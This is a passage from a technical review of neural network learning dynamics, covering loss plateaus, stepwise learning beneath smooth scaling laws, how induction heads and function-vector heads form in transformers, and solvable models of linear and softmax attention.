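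The comparison between the two datasets is imperfect because the theory assumes inputs with a mean of zero, but the reported eigenvalues appear to include the mean. MNIST pixels have an average brightness of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, and 0.131² + 0.308² matches the reported 0.112. The effect is much larger for Iris, whose flower measurements are all positive. After subtracting the means, the average eigenvalues are about 1.1 for Iris and 0.07 for MNIST, and the ratio between them falls from about 140 to about 17. Iris still has the larger average eigenvalue, but some of the difference between the loss curves may come from the means, which the theory leaves out.

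The study also used labels from a teacher and only two hidden neurons. A practical digit classifier has ten outputs, and Yoshida and Okada cite earlier work in which additional outputs made plateaus less severe. Their results show that how visible a plateau is can depend heavily on the inputs, so not seeing one on a single dataset is weak evidence against the theory. The results do not show that the spectrum of the data is the main reason plateaus are rare in practice.

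### When Gaussian inputs are good enough

The derivation of the overlap equations requires the sums J_k·x and B_m·x to be Gaussian, but not the inputs themselves. A sum of many weakly dependent numbers is approximately Gaussian even if the numbers are not. A network can then have the same learning curve on a dataset as on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance, a property called Gaussian equivalence. This equivalence is plausible when each neuron spreads its weights over many inputs, but it fails when a neuron concentrates its weights on a few pixels or when its weights point in a direction along which the data form separate clusters.

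Goldt, Mézard and colleagues used this property in *Modeling the Influence of Data Structure on Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) to solve a more realistic model of data, the hidden manifold model. A few Gaussian variables determine each input. A fixed matrix mixes them into a much longer list of numbers, and a nonlinear function transforms every entry. The label depends only on the hidden variables, much as a handwritten digit's identity depends on its shape and not on any single pixel. The inputs are not Gaussian, but the network's weighted sums of them become Gaussian in the limit of large dimensions, so equations for a set of overlaps still describe training. Goldt and colleagues had noticed that two-layer networks behave differently on MNIST than on unstructured Gaussian inputs, and their model reproduced the behaviour seen on MNIST.

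Gaussian substitutes also work better at the start of training than later. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class of CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance. Early in training, networks trained on the noise classified real images about as well as networks trained on real images, but they later fell behind. The researchers use the term "distributional simplicity bias" for networks' tendency to use means and covariances before more complicated statistics.

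Belrose and colleagues tested the idea in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) by editing images from one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another. Networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. This is stronger evidence than a match between accuracy curves, because it shows which statistics the networks were using. Rende and colleagues reported a similar order for transformers trained on text in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024). The models stopped improving on interactions among a few tokens while they were still learning interactions among many.

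A Gaussian model with the right covariance is therefore most reliable for plateaus early in training. A later plateau may end only once the network learns the shapes in an image or long-range patterns in a text, and the Gaussian data does not contain these.

### How steps add up to a smooth curve

Plateaus may also be hard to see because many small steps can merge into a smooth curve, as in the linear network with a thousand modes. Suppose a dataset consists of many separate tasks, and task k makes up a share of the data proportional to 1/k². The network learns each task in a single jump, after a wait inversely proportional to that task's share. If it learns the first task after one unit of time, it learns task k after k² units. The total loss is the share of the data in tasks not yet learned.

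| Time | Tasks learned | Remaining loss | Next drop, as a share of the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 3 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The loss on each task stays perfectly flat and then drops instantly, but after the first few tasks the total loss falls by about a factor of three for each tenfold increase in time. This is close to a power law, loss ∝ t^(−1/2), which is a straight line on log-log axes. A network can therefore learn in steps even when its total loss is smooth, and a sharp step in a toy model with one task does not imply a visible step in a network that learns thousands. The total loss shows a step only if one task accounts for a large share of the remaining loss or many tasks are learned at the same time.

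In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for scaling laws, the power laws by which loss falls as model size, data or training time increases. They assume that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge, or quanta, starting with those needed most often. If the frequency of the k-th most common piece is proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)) with training time t and as N^(−α) with the number of weights N. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 500 parity tasks with α = 0.4. The loss on each task dropped after a plateau, while the average over all tasks followed a smooth curve.

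*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the steps from a model of training, which Michaud and colleagues do not do. It applies the model described near the start to the same parity tasks. Each task follows its own logistic curve, with a growth rate proportional to the task's frequency. If each task starts at one ten-thousandth of its target, successive tasks in the example above would overlap from the fifth onwards, which makes the total even smoother.

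To match the ReLU network, Nam and colleagues had to slow the model down by a factor of 22. The predicted curves for five tasks then rose at the right times but were too steep towards the end, because several neurons in the network share each task and some lag behind. In a transformer trained on the same tasks, the tasks' emergence times also followed the predicted power of k. The model therefore predicts the timing of the steps more accurately than their exact shape.

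*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a Gaussian teacher-student model. In Saad and Solla's version, the teacher's neurons all have equal output weights, so the student learns them in one transition. Ren and colleagues instead give the p-th teacher neuron an output weight proportional to p^(−β). They also choose an activation function without a linear or quadratic part, so that the student takes a long time to find each neuron. They prove that the student finds the p-th neuron abruptly, at a time proportional to p^β, and that the total loss follows a power law, falling roughly as 1/t when β is 1. The student's neurons can compete for the same teacher neuron, which the parity model rules out by assumption.

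The exponent depends on the timing of the steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantisation model with a Domino model, in which the network learns tasks one at a time and each takes equally long. With frequencies proportional to 1/k², the loss falls as 1/t in the Domino model and as t^(−1/2) in the quantisation model, although the tasks and their order are the same. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the plateaus, the power law and its exponent from a single approximation for networks with near-zero weights.

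### Evidence from language models

Language does not divide into tasks as neatly as the parity data. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on single tokens (words or parts of words) across language models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it fell gradually over several sizes. This gradual improvement could mean that most predictions draw on several pieces of knowledge, but it would also be expected if learning itself is gradual. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also noted that some of the sharp drops might be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

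Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, repeated the analysis with more than 110 training runs, using models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. When they trained the same model from different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time, so noise is an unlikely explanation. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and recorded its midpoint as the learning time. The curves had very similar shapes when aligned at their midpoints. Using one shared shape and the distribution of learning times, they could reproduce the rate at which the total loss fell.

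This is the best evidence so far that the total loss of a language model hides more localised learning. It is less conclusive about how abrupt that learning is, because the width of each fitted curve was adjustable, and a wide S-curve also fits a gradual decline. Wang and colleagues then gave more weight in the training data to texts with many tokens whose learning times fell in the next stretch of training. The validation loss fell 11% faster, but a second method, which fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each text, gave a speed-up of about 12%. Predicting when the model will improve on a text is evidently useful whether or not the improvement comes in steps.

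A power law in the total loss is even weaker evidence for hidden steps, because other mechanisms produce one too. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) traces one such power law to the softmax and the cross-entropy loss that language models use. When the correct next token is nearly certain, this combination makes the loss fall as t^(−1/3), even if the data contain no power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that the learner's internal structure cannot be inferred from the shape alone. Even the soft committee machine can produce a power law. Richert and colleagues found that a student with as many neurons as its teacher approaches a perfect fit exponentially after specialisation, while a student with surplus neurons approaches it as 1/t², even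 though the teacher's neurons are all equally important.

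## Attention-only transformers and induction heads

A language model's total loss mostly falls smoothly during training, but it usually falls faster for a short stretch early on. Researchers have linked this drop to a circuit they first found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. They later saw attention heads with the same behaviour in models with billions of parameters, and some concluded that the circuit explains most of what language models learn from their prompts. That conclusion has held up less well than the finding that the circuit carries over to larger models.

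### What remains without the MLPs

In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector that starts out as a representation of its token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed models with at most two layers and left out the MLPs, which the researchers had found much harder to understand. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the researchers expected to understand less than a third of a full model this way.

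In return, the output becomes a sum that researchers can examine term by term. Let e_j be the starting vector of the token at position j. In a one-layer model, the scores for the token that follows position i are

scores(i) = Ue_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij UV_h e_j.

The matrix U converts a vector into a score for every possible next token. A^h_ij is the share of attention that head h gives to position j, and V_h determines what the head copies from there. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can represent how often one token follows another, as in "Barack Obama". Each of the other terms links the current token, an earlier token that the head attends to, and the predicted token. The softmax in A makes an attention-only transformer nonlinear, but if the attention shares stay fixed, the output is linear in the tokens.

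The formula implies a specific kind of mistake, because where a head attends does not depend on which token it will predict. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such faulty combinations in the weights of trained one-layer models.

### How the circuit completes a repeated phrase

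A second layer can use what the first layer has written, which makes a more general kind of copying possible. Suppose a text contains "the Dursleys had", split into the tokens "the", "Durs", "leys" and "had", and the current token is "Durs" again. (Real texts are longer, but the steps are the same.)

| Position | Token | Copied in by the first-layer head | Does the copy match the current token? |
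|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | nothing | no |
| 2 | Durs | the | no |
| 3 | leys | Durs | yes |
| 4 | had | leys | no |
| 5 (current) | Durs | had | no |

At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and adds a copy of the token there to the current vector. The vector at position 3 then represents both "leys" and the token before it, "Durs". In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Durs", with these copies. The copy at position 3 matches, so the head attends there and raises the probability of "leys". It does not attend to position 2, where "Durs" itself appears, because the copy stored there is of the token at position 1.

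The algebra shows why this takes two layers. A head's attention score between positions i and j has the form x_iᵀWx_j, where x_i and x_j are the vectors at those positions. In the first layer these are just e_i and e_j, so apart from position, the score depends only on the two tokens themselves. The previous-token head changes x_j to e_j + Pe_(j−1), where P is the matrix it copies with. The second-layer score then contains the term

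e_iᵀWPe_(j−1),

which can be large when the current token is the same as the token before position j.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless there, yet the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also supported the explanation, because the matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that they map tokens to themselves.

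### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The aim was to learn how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4 within a narrow window, between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training, depending on the model. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

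They call this a phase change, using the term loosely. It is also the only part of training where the loss curve steepens. A network linearised around its starting weights and trained with small steps could not reproduce that steepening. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change in some small models, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no such drop.

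One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so the researchers also changed the architecture to test the circuit more directly. They let each head mix the key at a position, the vector that other positions match against, with the key one position earlier:

k_j → σk_j + (1 − σ)k_(j−1),

where σ is a learned number between zero and one. This does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer should be enough for an induction head. The modified one-layer model did go through the phase change, and the modified two-layer model went through it earlier than the ordinary one. The analysis of the circuit predicted both results, and a general theory that deeper networks learn more abruptly would not have predicted the first.

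Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results for small models with MLPs were similar but harder to interpret, because in-context learning could also come from interactions between MLPs and attention.

### Why the circuit forms abruptly

A previous-token head does little to help copy phrases until another head uses its output, and an induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head exists. This resembles the product of weights in a linear network, where each weight learns slowly while the others are small. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by fixing part of a circuit in its finished form from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and observing how the rest developed.

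The network was a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each input contained two images with random labels, followed by a third image of the same class as one of the first two, and the network had to give the matching label. It first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where it gave equal weight to the two labels in the context. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

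For comparison, they used a model whose output is the product of three vectors, a, b and c. With single numbers in place of vectors, this is the three-weight chain from the section on deep linear networks. Fixing one of the three at its final value shortens the plateau, and fixing two removes it. Clamping the transformer had similar effects:

| Parts fixed from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
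| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Close to exponential |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth and exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the drop: the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. Earlier explanations had mostly overlooked copying because it seemed easy to learn. The division into parts also explained why the drop came later when the data had more image classes or more labels. More classes slowed only the learning of matching, while more labels slowed only the learning of copying. The loss curve of the whole network could not have shown this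 difference, since the drop was delayed in both cases.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the problem further. Their network has two attention layers with one head each, and its input is N pairs of items and labels followed by one of the items. It has 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of the items, or about 115,000 weights when D = 64. They prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training. In experiments, only three of these became large: α for attention to the previous token in the first layer, β for matching in the second, and γ for copying to the output. When they held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

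In 2023, Reddy proposed a model with three corresponding parameters but wrote the attention scores directly in terms of them, whereas Muşat and colleagues derive their parameters from gradient descent on the weights. Singh and colleagues point out that Reddy's evidence about the order of events was correlational, because it came from tracking measurements during training rather than intervening.

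In the theory of Muşat and colleagues, the three parameters always emerge in the order γ, β, α. An untrained softmax head attends to all positions equally, so its output already contains the correct label, diluted by the rest of the context. Passing this average on reduces the loss a little, so γ emerges in time proportional to N. The untrained first layer also gives each label a weak trace of the item before it. The second layer can use this trace to begin matching, but the two dilutions multiply, so β takes time proportional to N². Once matching works, better attention in the first layer helps a lot, and α follows quickly. The full circuit should therefore take about four times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles, and experiments on the same task agreed with the predicted growth.

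The two reduced models explain the plateau differently. If a, b and c all start at zero, they are stuck at a saddle point. Muşat and colleagues also start all their weights at zero, but the averaging still lets training begin. The delay in their model comes mainly from a gradient that shrinks as the context grows, rather than from small initial weights. Their account also fits the plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiment, where the network had learned to output labels from the context but not which one to choose.

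Neither study analysed text. The proof about the 19 numbers assumes that the data look the same after any rotation of the items or the labels, which is not true of words. The timing law also assumes that only the three parameters change during training and that the answer is always the label in the last pair.

### The weaker case for large models

Olsson and colleagues had direct evidence from small models but relied mainly on correlations for larger ones. They did not remove heads from the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they saved only about 15 snapshots of each, mostly at successive doublings of the number of training steps. Two changes that appear in the same snapshot could therefore have happened at quite different times.

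They also suggested that the phase change might instead be the point where a model first learns to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads and many other circuits to form together. Larger models have more heads for such circuits, so induction heads could account for a smaller share of their in-context learning.

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model made it plausible that induction heads do more than copy text. These heads copied random sequences as other induction heads do, but one also attended to the corresponding words in a translation. Another helped sort word pairs by categories such as month and animal, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. These were selected examples, so they do not show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

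Induction heads that behave the same way may use different mechanisms. The researchers identified induction heads in large models by their behaviour on random sequences, because they could not trace the weights through the MLPs. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second mechanism, in which a head finds the earlier copy of the current token, retrieves its position and moves one position forward. The small models in the study handle positions differently and could not use this mechanism.

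Olsson and colleagues described the evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational. Later summaries were often less cautious. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale transformers. Muşat and colleagues wrote that the work traced most of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads, without mentioning the difference between small and large models.

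### Induction heads in billion-parameter models

Researchers can now use public checkpoints to test the timing in larger models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models that use about a billion parameters for each token, at up to ten checkpoints each. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted an induction circuit as present when at least three heads each gave the correct position at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

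The study also tracked attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token whatever it is.

| Model | Training text, according to Xu | First checkpoint with an induction circuit | First checkpoint where at least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
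| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

The small models predicted the basic timing correctly, since all three larger models had the circuit within about the first 2% of training. But the dates in the table are upper limits. Pythia's previous checkpoint in the main series was at 1.1 billion tokens, and its strongest head already scored 2.5 times the threshold in a separate measurement at about 2 billion. OLMo already had two of its final three induction heads at 10 billion tokens. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion, so its circuit may have formed much earlier. The threefold difference between the two training texts is therefore uncertain, and the models also differ in other ways.

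The set of induction heads was less stable than the circuit's early appearance suggests. In each model, of all the heads that passed the test either when it was first passed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. Some early induction heads in Pythia became sinks, and removing them at the end of training no longer affected copying. Two of the strongest in OLMoE instead came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token. When Xu removed one of these at the end of training, accuracy on random sequences fell by 3.1 percentage points, a large share of the total of about 4–5%. A model that seldom copies correctly on this test can evidently still have heads with a clear induction pattern, or heads that contribute to copying without one.

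Attention sinks develop separately from the induction circuit. In the two OLMo models, it took 11 and 21 times as many training tokens for half of all heads to become sinks as it did for the induction circuit to appear. This contradicts the broader idea that a transformer's attention takes shape in one early transition, but it doesn't contradict the measurements of Olsson and colleagues, who did not study sinks. The separation is less clear in Pythia, where 11% of heads were already sinks at the checkpoint where the induction circuit first appeared.

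Xu found that sinks appeared more suddenly in some models than in others, but did not measure this for induction heads. In OLMo, the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, while it rose more gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. Xu attributes these differences to data and architecture together. However, the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, more than six times as long as the circuit took to appear, so the rise in OLMo may have been gradual too. Some of the variation could also be chance, because each model had only one training run.

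### Which heads carry few-shot learning

People usually care about in-context learning because a few examples in the prompt can show a model a new task, which is called few-shot learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's internal activity can make it perform the task without any examples.

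In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. To find induction heads, they measured attention on repeated random tokens.

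The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

This relationship had probably misled earlier researchers. Like earlier studies, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the strongest induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones, even when they removed up to 20% of all heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two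 kinds of head mattered about equally, so the small models that researchers first studied could not have shown the difference.

The choice of measure explains much of the remaining disagreement. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that few-shot learning was a different way to define in-context learning, but expected the two measures to be correlated on average. The same heads can therefore help a model predict the later parts of a text while contributing little to learning a task from ten examples.

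The comparison favours function-vector heads, because it selects them by their effect on few-shot answers but selects induction heads only by their attention patterns. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select and evaluate the heads, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Xu also found that some heads contribute to copying without showing the induction pattern. In OLMoE, removing one such head reduced copying accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Removing only the heads with the clearest pattern may therefore leave part of the circuit working. Redundancy can also hide a head's contribution. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker ones compensated.

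These problems make it hard to conclude that induction heads contribute nothing to few-shot learning, but they don't justify the claim that induction heads explain most of it. Other evidence also points to a small number of heads that represent the task. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts in which the model must infer which number to add to each input, and traced this ability to a few attention heads.

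Induction heads may still matter for how the function-vector heads develop. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them began as induction heads and lost the induction pattern as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and then kept rising.

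Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler copying mechanism, helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores are also important for few-shot learning. But their preferred explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. Singh and colleagues' clamping method allows this kind of intervention, but they used it only on two-layer networks.

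## Linear attention and the sharpness of transitions

The softmax makes even attention-only transformers hard to solve, so many theorists remove it too. The resulting model, called linear attention, reproduces several features of transformer training and lets theorists describe exactly how a network learns to use its context. But removing the softmax can change whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually, and so can smaller choices about how to parameterize the weights.

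### Attention with and without the softmax

An attention head computes a key k_j and a value v_j at every position j, and a query q_i at the current position i. The score q_i·k_j determines how strongly the value at j contributes to the output. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) gives both versions in the same notation. For N positions they are, in essence,

softmax attention: out_i = Σ_j [e^(q_i·k_j) / Σ_m e^(q_i·k_m)] v_j

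linear attention: out_i = (1/N) Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j.

With four positions, the two heads would weight the values as follows:

| Scores | Softmax | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| −2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.04, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | −0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

Unlike a softmax head, a linear head outputs nothing when its scores are zero, and its weights can be negative or grow without limit.

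Despite its name, linear attention is nonlinear in its input. The query, key and value all depend on the tokens, so the output contains products of three token entries. It also contains products of the query, key and value weights, which is why training can plateau.

Theorists usually train it on in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains N pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = w·x_n, followed by a new input x_q, and the network has to predict w·x_q. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the network cannot memorise it and has to use the examples. For this task, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, reduce the prediction of a single layer to

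ŷ = Σ_h v_h βᵀU_h x_q, where β = (1/N) Σ_n y_n x_n.

Here v_h is one number, the value weight of head h, and the matrix U_h combines the head's key and query weights. The other weights start at zero and stay there.

The model is solvable because the prompt enters the formula only through products of an entry of β and an entry of x_q, which contain no weights. Theorists can treat these products as the inputs of a linear network, compute their averages over the data once, and apply the theory of deep linear networks. With the softmax, the weights are inside the exponentials, so the averages change throughout training and usually have no simple formula. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) keeps the softmax on a similar task, but its analysis has to track a simplified set of quantities and drop higher-order terms.

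### Evidence that the substitute behaves like a transformer

Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, asked whether such a small model trains like a real transformer. Their main model had three layers of linear attention and no MLPs. It learned regression with five-dimensional inputs, usually from 20 examples per prompt. They looked for five features that earlier researchers had reported in full transformers:

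- Adam reduces the loss faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD).
- The noise in the gradient is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are fairly common.
- The largest curvature of the loss surface exceeds the median curvature by a bigger factor under SGD than under Adam.
- The loss curves less along Adam's steps than along those of SGD.
- The curvature tends to grow with the size of the gradient.

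All five appeared in the linear model, though the last did so only "to a certain extent". For the third, the ratio of largest to median curvature in full transformers had been 1.4 to 3.5 times as high with SGD as with Adam. In the linear model it was 1.6 to 9.6 times as high, although the highest values varied a lot between runs.

Most of this evidence is the weakest kind of agreement, since it shows only that the same phenomena occur in both models. Ahn and colleagues went further by changing the distribution of the inputs. Heavier-tailed inputs produced heavier-tailed gradient noise, but Adam's relative advantage was about as large with light-tailed inputs. Kunstner and colleagues had already found that Adam kept its advantage in full transformers even when they removed the gradient noise by using the whole dataset at every step. Both sets of results therefore indicate that noise is not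 the main cause of Adam's advantage.

None of the five features concerns plateaus or sudden drops. Ahn and colleagues also warn that their findings lack a theoretical foundation and that regression may not capture the relevant features of language. Some later work relies more heavily on the substitute. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks* (2025), for example, analyses training with linear attention, citing earlier studies as evidence that insights from linearised transformers carry over well to nonlinear attention.

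### One drop or several

In a real transformer, the key and query weights are separate matrices. Only their product affects the attention scores, so theorists often merge them into one matrix. With enough heads, the merged network can compute the same functions, but Zhang and colleagues showed that merging changes how the network trains.

With merged weights, the model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of β and x_q. It has one output, so it has only one mode to learn. When the initial weights are small, the loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is their scale, and then drops once. If all input directions vary equally, the whole loss curve has an exact sigmoid-shaped solution.

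With separate weights, each head multiplies three sets of trainable weights instead of two. Zhang and colleagues first consider heads of rank one, whose key and query weights are single vectors k and q. Training can now come to rest at 2^D different functions, where D is the input dimension. Each corresponds to a choice of which principal components of the inputs (the directions along which they vary independently) the network has learned. From small weights, training passes only D + 1 of these, because the network learns the components one at a time, starting with the one that varies most. While it learns a component with variance λ, one head's weights grow as

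dv/dt = λ²v² − (a term that stops the growth).

The escape time is therefore about 1/(λ²ε), so the merged and separate versions differ in the same way as linear chains with two and three weights.

In one experiment, the inputs had four components with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt contained 31 examples. The theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, with a final loss of 0.14, and the simulated curves closely matched these values. If both started at the same size, the last component would take 16 times as long to escape as the first.

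A third version removes the plateau. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, merge the key and query weights and fix the value weights. The output is then linear in the remaining weights, as in a linearised network.

| Weights that training changes | Factors multiplied together | Loss curve from small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Merged key-query matrix only | 1 | No plateau |
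| Merged key-query matrix and value | 2 | One plateau, one drop |
| Separate key, query and value (rank one) | 3 | Up to D plateaus and drops |

All three versions can reach the same kind of solution on this task. A theorist who used only one could conclude that networks learn in-context regression smoothly, in a single step, or in many steps, depending on which one they used.

The number of plateaus also depends on the rank of the heads. All the key and query vectors in a head share one value weight, so once the first pair has grown, the others in that head learn quickly. With eight components, Zhang and colleagues saw eight plateaus with heads of rank one, four clear ones with rank two, and two with rank four. Heads in language models have much higher ranks, so the rank-one model is probably a poor guide to how many visible stages their training has.

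This may also resolve an apparent conflict with Ahn and colleagues, who merged the two matrices for simplicity. They checked one case with separate matrices and found a "largely similar" loss curve. Their layers had only one head each, and if each head's matrices had full rank, the theory of Zhang and colleagues would predict just one conspicuous plateau, as with merged weights.

Zhang and colleagues then restored the softmax and changed nothing else. Merged weights again produced one drop in the loss, and separate rank-one weights produced several, although the loss fell slowly between drops instead of staying flat. The prediction about the number of stages therefore also holds with softmax, at least in one layer and on this task.

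The choice of optimiser can also remove the staircase. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions, and finds that linear attention trained with it learns all its heads at the same time.

Merging remains common even among researchers who know about its effects. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites the "markedly different" trajectories that Zhang and colleagues found, but still uses a merged matrix. Merging may be harmless in a proof about where training ends, but it isn't harmless in a claim about how many stages training goes through.

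### A copying task with two order parameters

Restoring the softmax did not change the number of stages, but it may change how sharp a transition is. Lavie and colleagues compared linear and softmax attention on copying the preceding token, which is what the first layer of an induction circuit does. In their main example, each sequence contains L = 25 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of V = 5. The correct output at each position is the token before it, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence.

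Their theory is Bayesian. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over the weights and asks how probable each attention pattern becomes once the network has to fit P training sequences. A pattern is an L × L matrix G, whose entries give the weight that each position places on every other. Averaging over all the weights that produce the same pattern gives the posterior distribution

p(G | data) ∝ e^(−S(G)).

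S has two main parts. The first measures how badly the pattern predicts the training labels, and it matters more as P grows. The second is a penalty that comes from the initial distribution, and it is higher for patterns that require large scores.

G has 625 entries when L is 25. But the task treats all tokens alike, and Lavie and colleagues use its symmetry to reduce G to a mixture of two patterns:

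G = u·(1/L)𝟙 + c·(1/√L)G*.

Every entry of 𝟙 is one, and G* has a one only where a position attends to its predecessor. The coefficients u and c are the order parameters. Equal attention to every position corresponds to u = 1 and c = 0. Perfect copying corresponds to u = 0 and c = 5. The preferred pattern has the u and c that minimise S.

### Why the softmax changes the order of the transition

In linear attention, the penalty for a pattern and its benefit are both proportional to the square of its coefficient when that coefficient is small. When data are scarce, the penalty is larger, and the best choice is u = c = 0, which switches the head off. As P grows, the benefit of attending everywhere exceeds the penalty, and u rises continuously from zero. This is a second-order transition, with the same kink as in the two-weight network with weight decay.

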